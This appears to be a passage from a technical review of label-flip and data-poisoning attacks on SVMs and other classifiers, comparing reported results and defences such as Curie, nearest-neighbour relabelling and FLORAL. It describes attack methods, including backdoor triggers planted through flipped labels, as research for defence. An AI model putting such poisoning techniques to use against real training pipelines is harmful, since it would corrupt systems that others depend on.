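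On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM lost less accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%, but the difference is only 12 of the 2,000 test images. At an accuracy of about 70%, the sampling error on a test set of this size is roughly one percentage point, or about 20 images. Khan and Abusager also used a single random seed, so a different draw of flips could reverse the order. The initial loss of 5.2 points is too large to be noise of this kind, but the figures don't show that further flips did more harm. The random forest's losses, between 4 and 15 images, are also too small to interpret.

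Random flips do limited damage here partly because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. Even with 20% of labels flipped, the true label outnumbers each wrong one by about 36 to 1 within a class. A random forest also takes a vote among many decision trees, 100 in this case, and a false label tends to mislead only some of them, and only for similar images. The forest was still vulnerable to deliberate poisoning. When Khan and Abusager put a small white square on 5% of the training images and relabelled them, the forest gave the attacker's chosen answer for at least 99% of test images with the square.

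### Separation, spread and room for the attacker

The differences between datasets are much larger when the poison is carefully optimised. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on linear SVMs, adding poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean training set. The four attacks did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied more than tenfold between datasets.

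To explain this, they projected the data onto the weight vector w of the clean SVM and measured three quantities. Separation is the distance between the average values of w·x in the two classes. Spread is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes. Size is the range of w·x over all samples the attacker may add. A dataset should resist poisoning if its separation is large compared with both its spread and its size.

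| Dataset | Error before | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (emails) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
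| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The error before the attack poorly predicts how much the attack will raise it. Adult had the highest starting error and one of the smallest rises, while the filtered Enron data had the lowest starting error and the largest rise. However, Adult fits the explanation only because the ratios exclude test samples that the clean SVM already misclassified. Including those samples lowers Adult's ratio of separation to spread from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's.

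For data with a single feature, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack. In their model, each class follows a normal distribution, poisoned samples must lie between −u and u, and the learner chooses only where to put the boundary and which side is positive. The best attack puts all the poison at the two ends, with labels that contradict the true order of the classes. If u is large enough, the learner swaps the two sides and gets most predictions wrong. Otherwise, the boundary only shifts. With equally large classes centred at −m and m, the swap happens when

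ε(1 + u) ≥ L₋ − L₊

Here ε is the number of poisoned samples as a share of the clean ones, L₊ is the average hinge loss on clean data with the sides correct, and L₋ is the loss with them swapped. With a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 3%, u must be about 53 for the sides to swap if the classes are centred at −1 and 1, and about 132 if they are centred at −3 and 3. Below these values, the shift in the boundary raises the error by less than 0.2 percentage points in either case. A real SVM can also shrink w gradually, so its accuracy may fall well before a complete swap.

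For linear SVMs with any number of features, they prove an upper limit on the error after poisoning:

error ≤ L(clean) + ε(1 + size)

L(clean) is the clean SVM's average loss on clean data. The bound holds because the learner could always keep the clean SVM, whose total loss on the poisoned data is at most the right-hand side. The SVM it learns has a total loss no higher than the clean SVM's, and each misclassified sample adds at least 1 to that loss. Good separation and low spread reduce the first term, and a small permitted range reduces the second.

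The limit is loose, since even a tighter numerical version allowed an error of 20.1% on ones and sevens and 34.9% on Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. Datasets that look resistant may therefore be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has found.

Suya and colleagues also tested the explanation with two experiments on MNIST. When they let the attacker use pixel values up to 10 instead of 1, the attack raised the error on ones and sevens by 15.6 points instead of 2.4, although the clean data stayed the same. In the second experiment, they replaced the 30% of images furthest from the boundary with copies of images close to it. The attack then raised the error by 8.1 points instead of 2.4, while the error before the attack hardly changed. This result is harder to interpret because the ratio of separation to size also fell.

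The theory covers attackers who add samples. An attacker who only flips labels cannot place points outside the range of the genuine data, which may be why the variant of ALFA tested on Enron did so little damage. Overlap between the classes should still help this attacker, because it then takes fewer flips to outweigh the true labels near the boundary.

### The parameter C

A smaller C limits how far each false label can move the boundary. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* measured this effect with gradient attacks on SVMs that separate eights from nines. Each SVM had 500 clean training samples, and the results are averages over ten data splits. The attacker knew everything about the SVM, and the poison is given as a percentage of the whole training set, including the poison itself.

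| Kernel | C | Error, no attack | Error, 5% poison | Error, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 4% | 30% | 34% |
| Linear | 0.01 | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| RBF | 100 | 3% | 21% | 37% |
| RBF | 1 | 3% | 5% | 14% |

The two linear SVMs were equally accurate on clean data, but 5% poison raised one's error by 26 points and the other's by 2.

This protection is weaker than it appears in the table. When the attacker computed the poison on a strongly regularised logistic regression instead, 20% poison raised the error to 26% for the SVM with C = 0.01 and to 40% for the SVM with C = 100. Poison computed on the SVM with C = 0.01 itself raised that SVM's error to only 9%. A small C therefore still helped, but part of its apparent benefit came from the gradient search working poorly against that SVM.

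Values of C are hard to compare across training sets of different sizes because, when the losses are averaged over n samples, C corresponds to a weight of λ = 1/(nC) on ½‖w‖². With 500 samples, C = 100 corresponds to λ = 0.00002 and C = 0.01 to λ = 0.2. Suya and colleagues used λ = 0.09 for their SVMs and report that their conclusions hardly depend on the choice. That is close to the strongly regularised end of this range, so their finding doesn't contradict the large effect of C.

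In practice, a learner may choose the regularisation after the data has been poisoned. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Lupu, 2023) models an attack that accounts for this choice. In its experiments, fixing the regularisation in advance could harm performance, while learning it on a small trusted dataset dampened the attack. An experiment with a fixed C can therefore overstate the damage to a learner that has such a dataset. Khan and Abusager do not report tuning C, and their SVM's accuracy on clean MNIST was six points below that of logistic regression, another linear classifier. Poor settings may explain some of the SVM's losses.

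### The kernel and the size of the training set

The experiments on eights and nines do not show that either kernel is safer. At C = 100, the linear SVM lost more accuracy with 5% poison, and the RBF SVM lost more with 20%. Demontis and colleagues conclude that non-linear models are generally more robust, but their evidence comes from attacks that add samples. The label-flip experiments of Xiao and colleagues showed no such advantage for the RBF kernel.

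Adding clean data dilutes a fixed number of false labels, but it does not remove the threat from an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data. Suya and colleagues prove that, for suitably regularised learners, the damage from the best attack approaches a limit as the training set grows, and that this limit is determined by the underlying distribution and the attacker's share.

In small training sets, an attacker can also exploit chance patterns in the sample. Dogfish has 1,800 training images and many features, and the attacker in the 2023 experiments could see the test data. Poison equal to 0.1% of the clean data, or about two images, raised the test error from 0.8% to 9.5% but the error on clean training images only from 0.1% to 0.8%. At 3%, the test error was 31.8% and the clean training error was 6.5%. Suya and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the test data. They considered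 both errors when reporting the Dogfish results because an attacker who could not see the test images would probably do less damage.

### Flipping labels without knowing the learner

Most of the attacks described so far require the attacker to know the victim's learning algorithm. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) tests attacks in which the attacker has the training data but has to guess the algorithm. The attacker computes label flips against a substitute model and hopes that they also work on the victim's model.

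Their algorithm first trains a target model on reversed labels. It then looks for label flips that increase the cosine of the angle between the substitute's weight vector w and the target's. Each flip can temporarily take a fractional value, as in ALFA's relaxation. At each step, the algorithm follows an approximate gradient, converts the largest values into real flips and retrains the substitute. The gradient is approximate because the algorithm treats the dual weights αᵢ as fixed, so changing label i moves w by αᵢxᵢ.

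Zhao and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels using five substitutes and tested the results on eight kinds of victim. The table shows the victims' accuracy for two of the substitutes:

| Dataset | Flips from linear SVM, linear SVM victim | Flips from linear SVM, RBF victim | Flips from RBF SVM, linear SVM victim | Flips from RBF SVM, RBF victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian (690 samples) | 40% | 49% | 82% | 55% |
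| Spambase (4,601 samples) | 45% | 55% | 83% | 54% |
| Skin (5,000 samples) | 56% | 58% | 94% | 38% |

Label flips computed on a linear SVM lowered the test accuracy of both linear and RBF SVMs, but flips computed on an RBF SVM left the linear SVM fairly accurate. This is probably because a straight boundary moves far only if the false labels pull it in the same direction. Such labels tend to fill a large region, so a curved boundary will follow them too. An attack on an RBF SVM can instead use separate groups of flips that each bend the boundary locally, and their pulls on a straight boundary may cancel out.

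These accuracies probably measure how well each victim recovers the true labels of its training samples, not how well it classifies new data. One victim, a nearest-neighbour classifier, copies the label of the most similar training sample. Its accuracy was between 69% and 75% in all 15 tests. If it classifies its own training samples, each one's nearest neighbour is normally itself, so flipping 30% of the labels gives an accuracy of 70%. Zhao and colleagues state that they used training data when comparing their algorithm with ALFA. Their algorithm did more damage in that comparison, but they kept the best of 50 runs.

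### When the training data are unknown too

The attacker in the study by Demontis and colleagues knows the features but neither the learner nor its training data, and trains the substitute on other data from the same source. The table shows the test error on eights and nines with 20% poison:

| Substitute | Linear SVM, C = 100 | Linear SVM, C = 0.01 | RBF SVM, C = 100 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
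| None (no attack) | 4% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Linear SVM, C = 100 | 29% | 6% | 15% | 5% |
| Linear SVM, C = 0.01 | 10% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Logistic regression, C = 0.01 | 40% | 26% | 4% | 5% |
| RBF SVM, C = 100 | 37% | 5% | 42% | 5% |
| The victim itself, full knowledge | 34% | 9% | 37% | not tested |

The attack worked about as well when the attacker lacked the training data. When the substitute was the same kind of SVM with the same C, the error was 29% without the training data and 34% with it for one victim, 9% in both cases for another, and 42% and 37% for the third. This answers a question that the 2012 attack left open. Guessing the wrong C or kernel could matter much more.

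To explain when an attack carries over, Demontis and colleagues approximate the effect of moving a poisoned sample a short distance d:

rise in the victim's loss ≈ d · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ

Here ∇L is the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to the sample's features, and θ is the angle between this gradient and the substitute's. The length of the victim's gradient sets the largest possible effect, and the angle determines how much of it the attacker achieves. The effect also depends on how much the substitute's loss varies from one training set to another. If it varies a lot, the attacker may find a maximum of the substitute's loss that is not a maximum of the victim's.

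Demontis and colleagues found that alignment mattered more than this variation for poisoning, and they advise attackers to match the victim's level of regularisation. But the evidence for alignment is modest. On eights and nines, alignment had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ratio between the errors achieved with and without a substitute. The formula implies that a substitute can never do more damage than the victim's own gradient, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Yet the strongly regularised logistic regression did more damage to the SVM with C = 0.01 than that SVM's own gradient did. The formula describes only one short step, whereas an attack takes many.

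Attacks on linear models also worked against RBF models in the label-flip experiments, but in the other study, poison optimised against the logistic regression hardly affected the RBF SVM with C = 100. The kind of attack may explain the difference. The digits optimised against strongly regularised models were visibly distorted, and a flexible classifier can fit unusual samples without changing its other predictions. Demontis and colleagues suggest this is why random forests resisted the attacks. Flipped labels belong to ordinary samples, which are harder for a classifier to isolate.

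### Comparing figures from different papers

In the 2012 attack on an SVM separating ones from sevens, one added digit, less than 1% of the training set, raised the error to 15–20% in the runs shown. In the 2023 experiments on the same digits, 3% poison raised it by only 2.4 percentage points. Comparing these results directly is misleading because the gap reflects differences in the experiments, not a change in how hard the digits are to poison. The 2012 SVM had 100 training samples, while the 2023 one had about 13,000. The 2012 experiment also used weaker regularisation (λ of about 0.01, compared with 0.09), and its figures came from the best of five attempts. Suya and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for relying on such small samples, and some for using poisoned samples that could not occur in real data.

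Poisoning budgets also need converting before they can be compared. Adding 125 samples to 500 is 20% poison in the study by Demontis and colleagues, who divide by the enlarged set, but 25% by the definition Suya and colleagues use. Neither is equivalent to flipping 20% of the labels. The budget an attack needs also depends on its aim. Gupta and colleagues report that changing an average of as little as 3% of labels can be enough to change a chosen prediction, but this is weak evidence of how a 3% budget affects overall accuracy.

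How to interpret a rise in error depends on the starting error and the number of classes. A rise of about three points multiplied the error by ten for telling sixes from nines, but by only 1.15 for the Adult dataset. Guessing gives an error of 50% with two equally common classes but 90% with ten. Comparisons between attacks are safer within one study, where the attacks share the same data splits, tuning and budget, provided each gets the same number of attempts.

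Test accuracy can fall only slightly because the search for an attack was weak, even if the classifier is not robust. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best attack on a distribution never does less damage as the attacker's budget grows. On Enron, several of the attacks they tested did less damage at higher budgets, so those attacks cannot have been optimal.

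## Correcting, filtering and training against false labels

Weak attacks can make both classifiers and defences look more robust than they are. Most of the defences below were tested against attackers who knew nothing about them, so their results are closer to a best case than a worst case. Some defences change the SVM's training problem, some remove suspicious labels before training, and one trains the SVM against a simulated attacker.

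### Treating every label as doubtful

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed a corrected SVM in their 2011 work on label flips. They assume that every training label is false with the same probability μ, independently of the others. The dual problem contains the product yᵢyⱼ for each pair of samples. This product has the wrong sign if exactly one of the two labels is false, which happens with probability 2μ(1 − μ). On average, false labels therefore shrink the product by a factor of

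S = 1 − 4μ(1 − μ)

The product of a label with itself is always 1, so it does not shrink. The correction multiplies every off-diagonal kernel entry by S and leaves the diagonal alone, which turns the dual objective into

½ S Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + ½ (1 − S) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) αᵢ² − Σᵢ αᵢ

The new middle term penalises the square of each weight, so spreading the same total weight over more samples reduces the penalty. With μ = 10%, S is 0.64, and under an RBF kernel a weight of 1 adds a penalty of 0.18 if it is on a single sample and 0.018 if it is spread evenly over ten. In the example with samples at −2, −1, 1 and 2, the ordinary SVM gives the outer samples no weight, but with μ = 25% they get 1/21 each. When more samples share the weight, an attacker gains less from falsifying any one of them.

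The correction helped mainly at high values of C. A low C already prevents any sample from gaining much weight, so the penalty adds little. The defender also has to choose μ, and can't do so by ordinary cross-validation because the held-out labels come from the same poisoned data. A classifier that reproduces the false labels would score well on them.

A more basic weakness is that the correction assumes errors are independent. An attacker chooses flips that pull the boundary in the same direction, and ALFA still did great damage to the corrected SVM in 2012. Bal and colleagues later tested the correction against the tilting attack on the Moon dataset, with μ matched to the true share of false labels. With 10% of the labels flipped, the final accuracy was 93.0% for the corrected SVM and 88.6% for the ordinary one. With 25% flipped, both were about 72% accurate. The correction also lowered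 accuracy on clean labels by nearly three percentage points.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

A defender can filter the training data to find false labels instead of tolerating them. Paudice and colleagues expect an aggressive attacker to flip samples far from the boundary, where a false label differs from those around it. Their defence finds the most common label among each training sample's k nearest neighbours and assigns it to the sample if at least a fraction η of those neighbours have it. The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

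Paudice and colleagues tested their relabelling defence on linear classifiers with 100 training samples, against their own greedy attack. Without the defence, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 on the breast cancer data, by 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and by 4.5 on spam. With it, the error stayed close to its clean level on the cancer and spam data and rose very slightly on the digits. On clean labels, the defence made the classifier slightly worse. They report only these errors, not how many false labels the method found or how many true ones it changed.

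The main experiment used η = 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has a share of at least one half, so this setting replaces every sample's label with the majority label among its neighbours. The classifier then learns from the predictions of a nearest-neighbour rule. This works if true labels form a majority almost everywhere, but an attacker who concentrates the flips can reverse a local majority. If six of a sample's ten neighbours have false labels, the defence gives that sample a false label. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated flips to future work. They also chose k, the number of neighbours, on a validation set that the attacker could not alter, so the defender needs some trusted data.

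Bal and colleagues later found that relabelling as a defence can make an SVM less accurate. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, an ordinary SVM was about 86% accurate, but relabelling reduced this to 71%. On clean Moon data, relabelling lowered accuracy by nearly nine percentage points with one choice of SVM settings and did not lower it with two others.

### Filtering within clusters

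*Curie* deletes suspicious samples instead of relabelling them. Its starting point is that a poisoned sample may look ordinary by its features and stand out only when the filter also considers its label. The method works as follows:

1. Reduce the number of features and group similar samples with a clustering algorithm, ignoring the labels.
2. Add the label to each sample as an extra feature, multiplied by a weight ω.
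3. Compute each sample's average squared distance to others in its cluster.
4. Delete samples whose average distance is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

A false label in a cluster of true ones adds about ω² to most of the distances in step 3, so the mislabelled sample stands out.

The main test used 2,500 images of zeros and ones, a linear SVM with C = 1 and samples poisoned by the 2012 gradient attack. As the number of added samples rose from 0 to 125, accuracy without the filter fell from 99.2% to 85.1%. With the filter, it stayed between 98.9% and 99.1%. With 125 added samples, the SVM misclassified 22.1% of negative samples without the filter and 1.9% with it.

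These results suggest that the filter caught most of the poison, but *Curie* gives neither a detection rate nor the number of genuine images deleted. If the distances followed a normal distribution, the cut-off would delete 5% of the samples (125 of the 2,500) even from a clean set. Losing that many did little harm here because zeros and ones are easy to tell apart.

The cut-off also limits the share of false labels the filter can handle. Suppose a share p of the samples have false labels and the same large distance, while all the others have the same small one. The false labels then lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, which is 4.4 at p = 5%, 2 at 20% and 1.5 at 30%. In this idealised case, the filter deletes every false label at 20% and none at 30%. A lower cut-off would catch them but might delete more genuine data.

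The choice of ω also matters. With 2% poison, accuracy was 99.2% for ω between 1,000 and 5,000, but 94.8% for ω = 1 and 91.7% for ω = 10,000. The last two figures are worse than the 95.7% achieved with no filter. *Curie* describes the method as not very sensitive to ω, but this is true only over the middle of this range.

The filter compares samples only within a cluster, so an attacker might evade it by placing a group of mislabelled samples away from the genuine data, where they could form their own cluster and all have the same label. *Curie* left open whether the same sample could both pass the filter and poison the SVM. The 2018 attacks on the Enron spam data, which were designed to evade other common filters, raised the error from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data.

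### Filters built for one attack

A defender who knows which attack to expect can look for its particular traces. Beta poisoning places its samples close together near the mean of the attacked class. Ordinary outlier filters look for isolated samples, so this habit could help the poison pass them. Gulciftci and Gursoy use it against the attack with four rules:

- The proximity rule flags samples that are unusually close to their nearest neighbours.
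- The neighbourhood rule compares the majority label among a sample's nearest neighbours with the majority in a group twice as large, and flags the sample if they differ.
- The clustering rule measures how far samples of one class are from the mean of the other class, groups these distances and flags the nearest group.
- The mean-distance rule uses the same distances with a fixed threshold.

They tested the rules on pairs of classes with a poisoning rate of 20%. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned samples that a rule flagged, and precision is the share of flagged samples that were poisoned.

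| Rule | Digits: recall | Digits: precision | CIFAR-10: recall | CIFAR-10: precision | CIFAR-100: recall | CIFAR-100: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Neighbourhood | 100% | 54.5% | 98.0% | 61.9% | 95.0% | 39.3% |
| Clustering | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Mean distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

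Three of the rules delete almost no good data, but the neighbourhood rule deletes much more. On the digits, it flagged all the poisoned samples and about a fifth of the genuine ones. Many of those genuine samples were probably close to the boundary, where the two majorities can differ without any attack.

The perfect scores depend on thresholds that Gulciftci and Gursoy chose to maximise accuracy, which requires knowing which samples are poisoned. The proximity rule worked best with a threshold between 3 and 5 on both the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Lower thresholds missed poisoned samples, and higher ones flagged genuine samples. A defender with other data would have to find the right range without knowing which samples are poisoned. The clustering and mean-distance rules also require the defender to know which class is under attack, although the defender could run them once for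 each class.

An attacker could probably evade the proximity rule by spreading out the poisoned samples, though the attack might then do less damage. Gulciftci and Gursoy did not test such an attack, and they measured only detection, not the accuracy of classifiers trained on the filtered data.

### What a detection score leaves out

Detecting more false labels doesn't always produce a safer model. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this by retraining a neural network on the data that several of their filters kept. The attacker used the method from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* to flip 1,500 (3%) of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, so that the network would mistake one class for another whenever an image contained a trigger.

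They first varied the features that a filter uses. They tested a rule that counts how many of an image's neighbours have a different label, and computed the probability that it ranks a false label as more suspicious than a true one. A useless rule scores 0.5. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the rule scored 0.546 on features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, an image network trained without these labels, and 0.995 on features from a network trained on clean labels. Training on the false labels had made the features of mislabelled images more like those of their false class, so the images no longer stood out. An SVM with a fixed kernel avoids this problem if its features were computed without the labels.

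The best filter in these tests compares each image with the average features of every class and flags it if another class fits better than the assigned one. The cost of catching 90% of the false labels depended heavily on the classes:

| Attack | Filter | Images deleted | Clean images among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks classified as deer | Class averages | 1,419 | 69 |
| Trucks classified as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 8,555 |
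| Dogs classified as cats | Class averages | 3,432 | 2,082 |
| Dogs classified as cats | SPECTRE | Never caught 90% | – |

SPECTRE, an earlier filter, searches the features of the poisoned network itself. On dogs and cats, it caught only 85% of the false labels even after deleting half of every class.

These counts use a cut-off chosen with knowledge of the false labels. With a cut-off a real defender could set, the class-average filter deleted 2,981 images in the truck attack. Retraining then reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% and raised accuracy on clean images from 89.5% to 92.2%. The dog attack's success rate fell from 94.7% to about 24%.

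When each filter deleted the same number of images in the dog attack, 2,728, the ranking score was a poor guide to the result:

| Filter | Ranking score | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |

Confident Learning is a standard method for finding label errors. The class-average filter gave the best protection despite having the lowest score. The score covers the ranking of all 50,000 images, but a filter deletes only the highest-ranked ones.

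The class-average filter was also the easiest to evade. When the attacker chose flips to avoid it, it caught only 1.4% of them in the dog attack, while the neighbour rule caught 58.5%. But changing filters did not reliably stop the attack. In a retraining test against an attacker who targeted the class averages, switching to the neighbour rule raised the share of flips caught from 28% to 45%, but lowered the attack's success rate by only about two percentage points, a difference too small for three runs to confirm. Dey and Islam also warn that DINOv2 learned from web pictures that resemble CIFAR-10, so its features may be less useful for medical scans or satellite images.

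### Training against an attacker who keeps flipping

FLORAL, the defence by Bal and colleagues, trains an SVM while a simulated attacker flips a few labels in every round, so that the final boundary depends less on any small group of labels. It does not involve identifying which labels are false.

They describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The learner leads by setting the dual weights αᵢ. The attacker responds by flipping the labels of k samples with large weights, because these have the most influence on the boundary. The learner then tries to minimise the ordinary dual objective with the altered labels ỹ. The game is not zero-sum, since the attacker maximises the total weight of the flipped samples, not the learner's loss. One round works as follows:

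1. Rank the samples by their current weights and take the top B.
2. Choose k of these at random and flip their labels. In the experiments, B was 2k.
3. Compute the gradient of the dual objective, Q̃α − 1, where Q̃ᵢⱼ = ỹᵢỹⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), and take a small step against it.
4. Move the result to the nearest weights that lie between 0 and C and satisfy Σᵢ αᵢỹᵢ = 0.

The next round starts again from the labels the learner was given. Step 4 is easy to compute. If z is the result of step 3, the new weights are zᵢ − νỹᵢ, clipped to the range from 0 to C, where the single number ν is chosen so that the new weights multiplied by their labels ỹᵢ sum to zero.

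In the four-sample example, the SVM starts with a weight of ½ on each of the samples at −1 and 1 and zero on the others. Suppose the attacker flips the sample at 1. The gradient is then −1 for every sample, so a step of size 0.1 raises all four weights by 0.1. After step 4, the samples at −1 and 1 have a weight of 0.23 each, and the sample at 2 has 0.47. One round has therefore moved weight from the samples the attacker is most likely to flip to a sample that had none.

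### Does the game settle down?

Bal and colleagues prove that weights that start close enough to an equilibrium of the game stay close and converge to it if the steps are small. Near the equilibrium, the same k samples have the largest weights, so the attacker flips the same labels every time. The learner then solves an ordinary SVM problem with fixed labels.

This argument works only if there is a clear gap between the kth and the (k + 1)th largest weights. Every error support vector has a weight of exactly C, and an SVM trained on false labels usually has many of them. If more than k samples have weight C, there is no gap and the proof does not apply. The proof also assumes that the attacker always picks the top k samples, but the algorithm picks k at random from the top B, so its labels can keep changing.

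The proof also has a technical gap. It relies on small enough steps always shrinking the distance, measured as the largest difference in any one weight. For an RBF kernel, that holds only if each sample's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1, which is clearly not true for 500 points in a plane. Using Euclidean distance instead would repair the local result. A second result is meant to guarantee convergence from any starting point, but its extra condition uses the same flawed measure and requires more than four margin support vectors for every flipped label. The evidence for FLORAL is therefore mainly experimental.

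### How accurate FLORAL is

The main test used the Moon data, with 500 training samples, an RBF kernel and C = 10. Bal and colleagues flipped the labels of samples far from the boundary of a linear classifier. The table shows test accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs:

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Corrected kernel | Relabelling | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
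| None | 96.6% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

FLORAL was the most accurate method when 15% or more of the labels were flipped, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean data. The other defences often did no better than the ordinary SVM. Small differences mean little, however, because another table in the same paper gives FLORAL an accuracy of 95.4% with 10% of the labels flipped, almost five points higher than here, apparently with the same settings.

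On other data the advantage was smaller. For handwritten ones and sevens with 25% of the labels flipped, final accuracy was 83.0% for FLORAL, 82.2% for Curie and 74.1% for the ordinary SVM. Curie's highest accuracy during training was 88.7%, above FLORAL's 85.3%, although a defender would need clean test labels to know when to stop. The test also favoured FLORAL, because the attacker used the same rule as the simulated attacker. Against the tilting attack on Moon, FLORAL and the corrected kernel were almost equally accurate with 5% and 10% of the labels flipped. At 25%, FLORAL's accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 79.1% for relabelling.

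In the film-review test, nearly all of FLORAL's improvement over the language model RoBERTa came from replacing RoBERTa's own classifier with an SVM. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa was 77.2% accurate, an ordinary SVM using features taken from RoBERTa reached 85.8%, and FLORAL reached 86.4% on the same features. Bal and colleagues do not make clear whether those features came from a model trained on clean or poisoned labels, and Dey and Islam's results suggest that this could matter a great deal.

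Part of FLORAL's benefit may come from undoing the real attack. On Moon, the simulated attacker's flips corrected 25–35% of the false labels. They also made some true labels false, so the simulated attacker cannot serve as a filter. The best number of flips was small on clean data and larger on heavily poisoned data. The main Moon results use the best number for each case, while the competing defences use settings matched to the true share of false labels. In practice, a defender knows neither the best number of flips nor the share of false labels, and trimming preference pairs faces the same difficulty.

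Bal and colleagues also tested FLORAL against ALFA and the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues, and report that FLORAL kept its advantage. They did not test it against the clusters attack of Xiao and colleagues or against an attacker who knows that the learner uses FLORAL.
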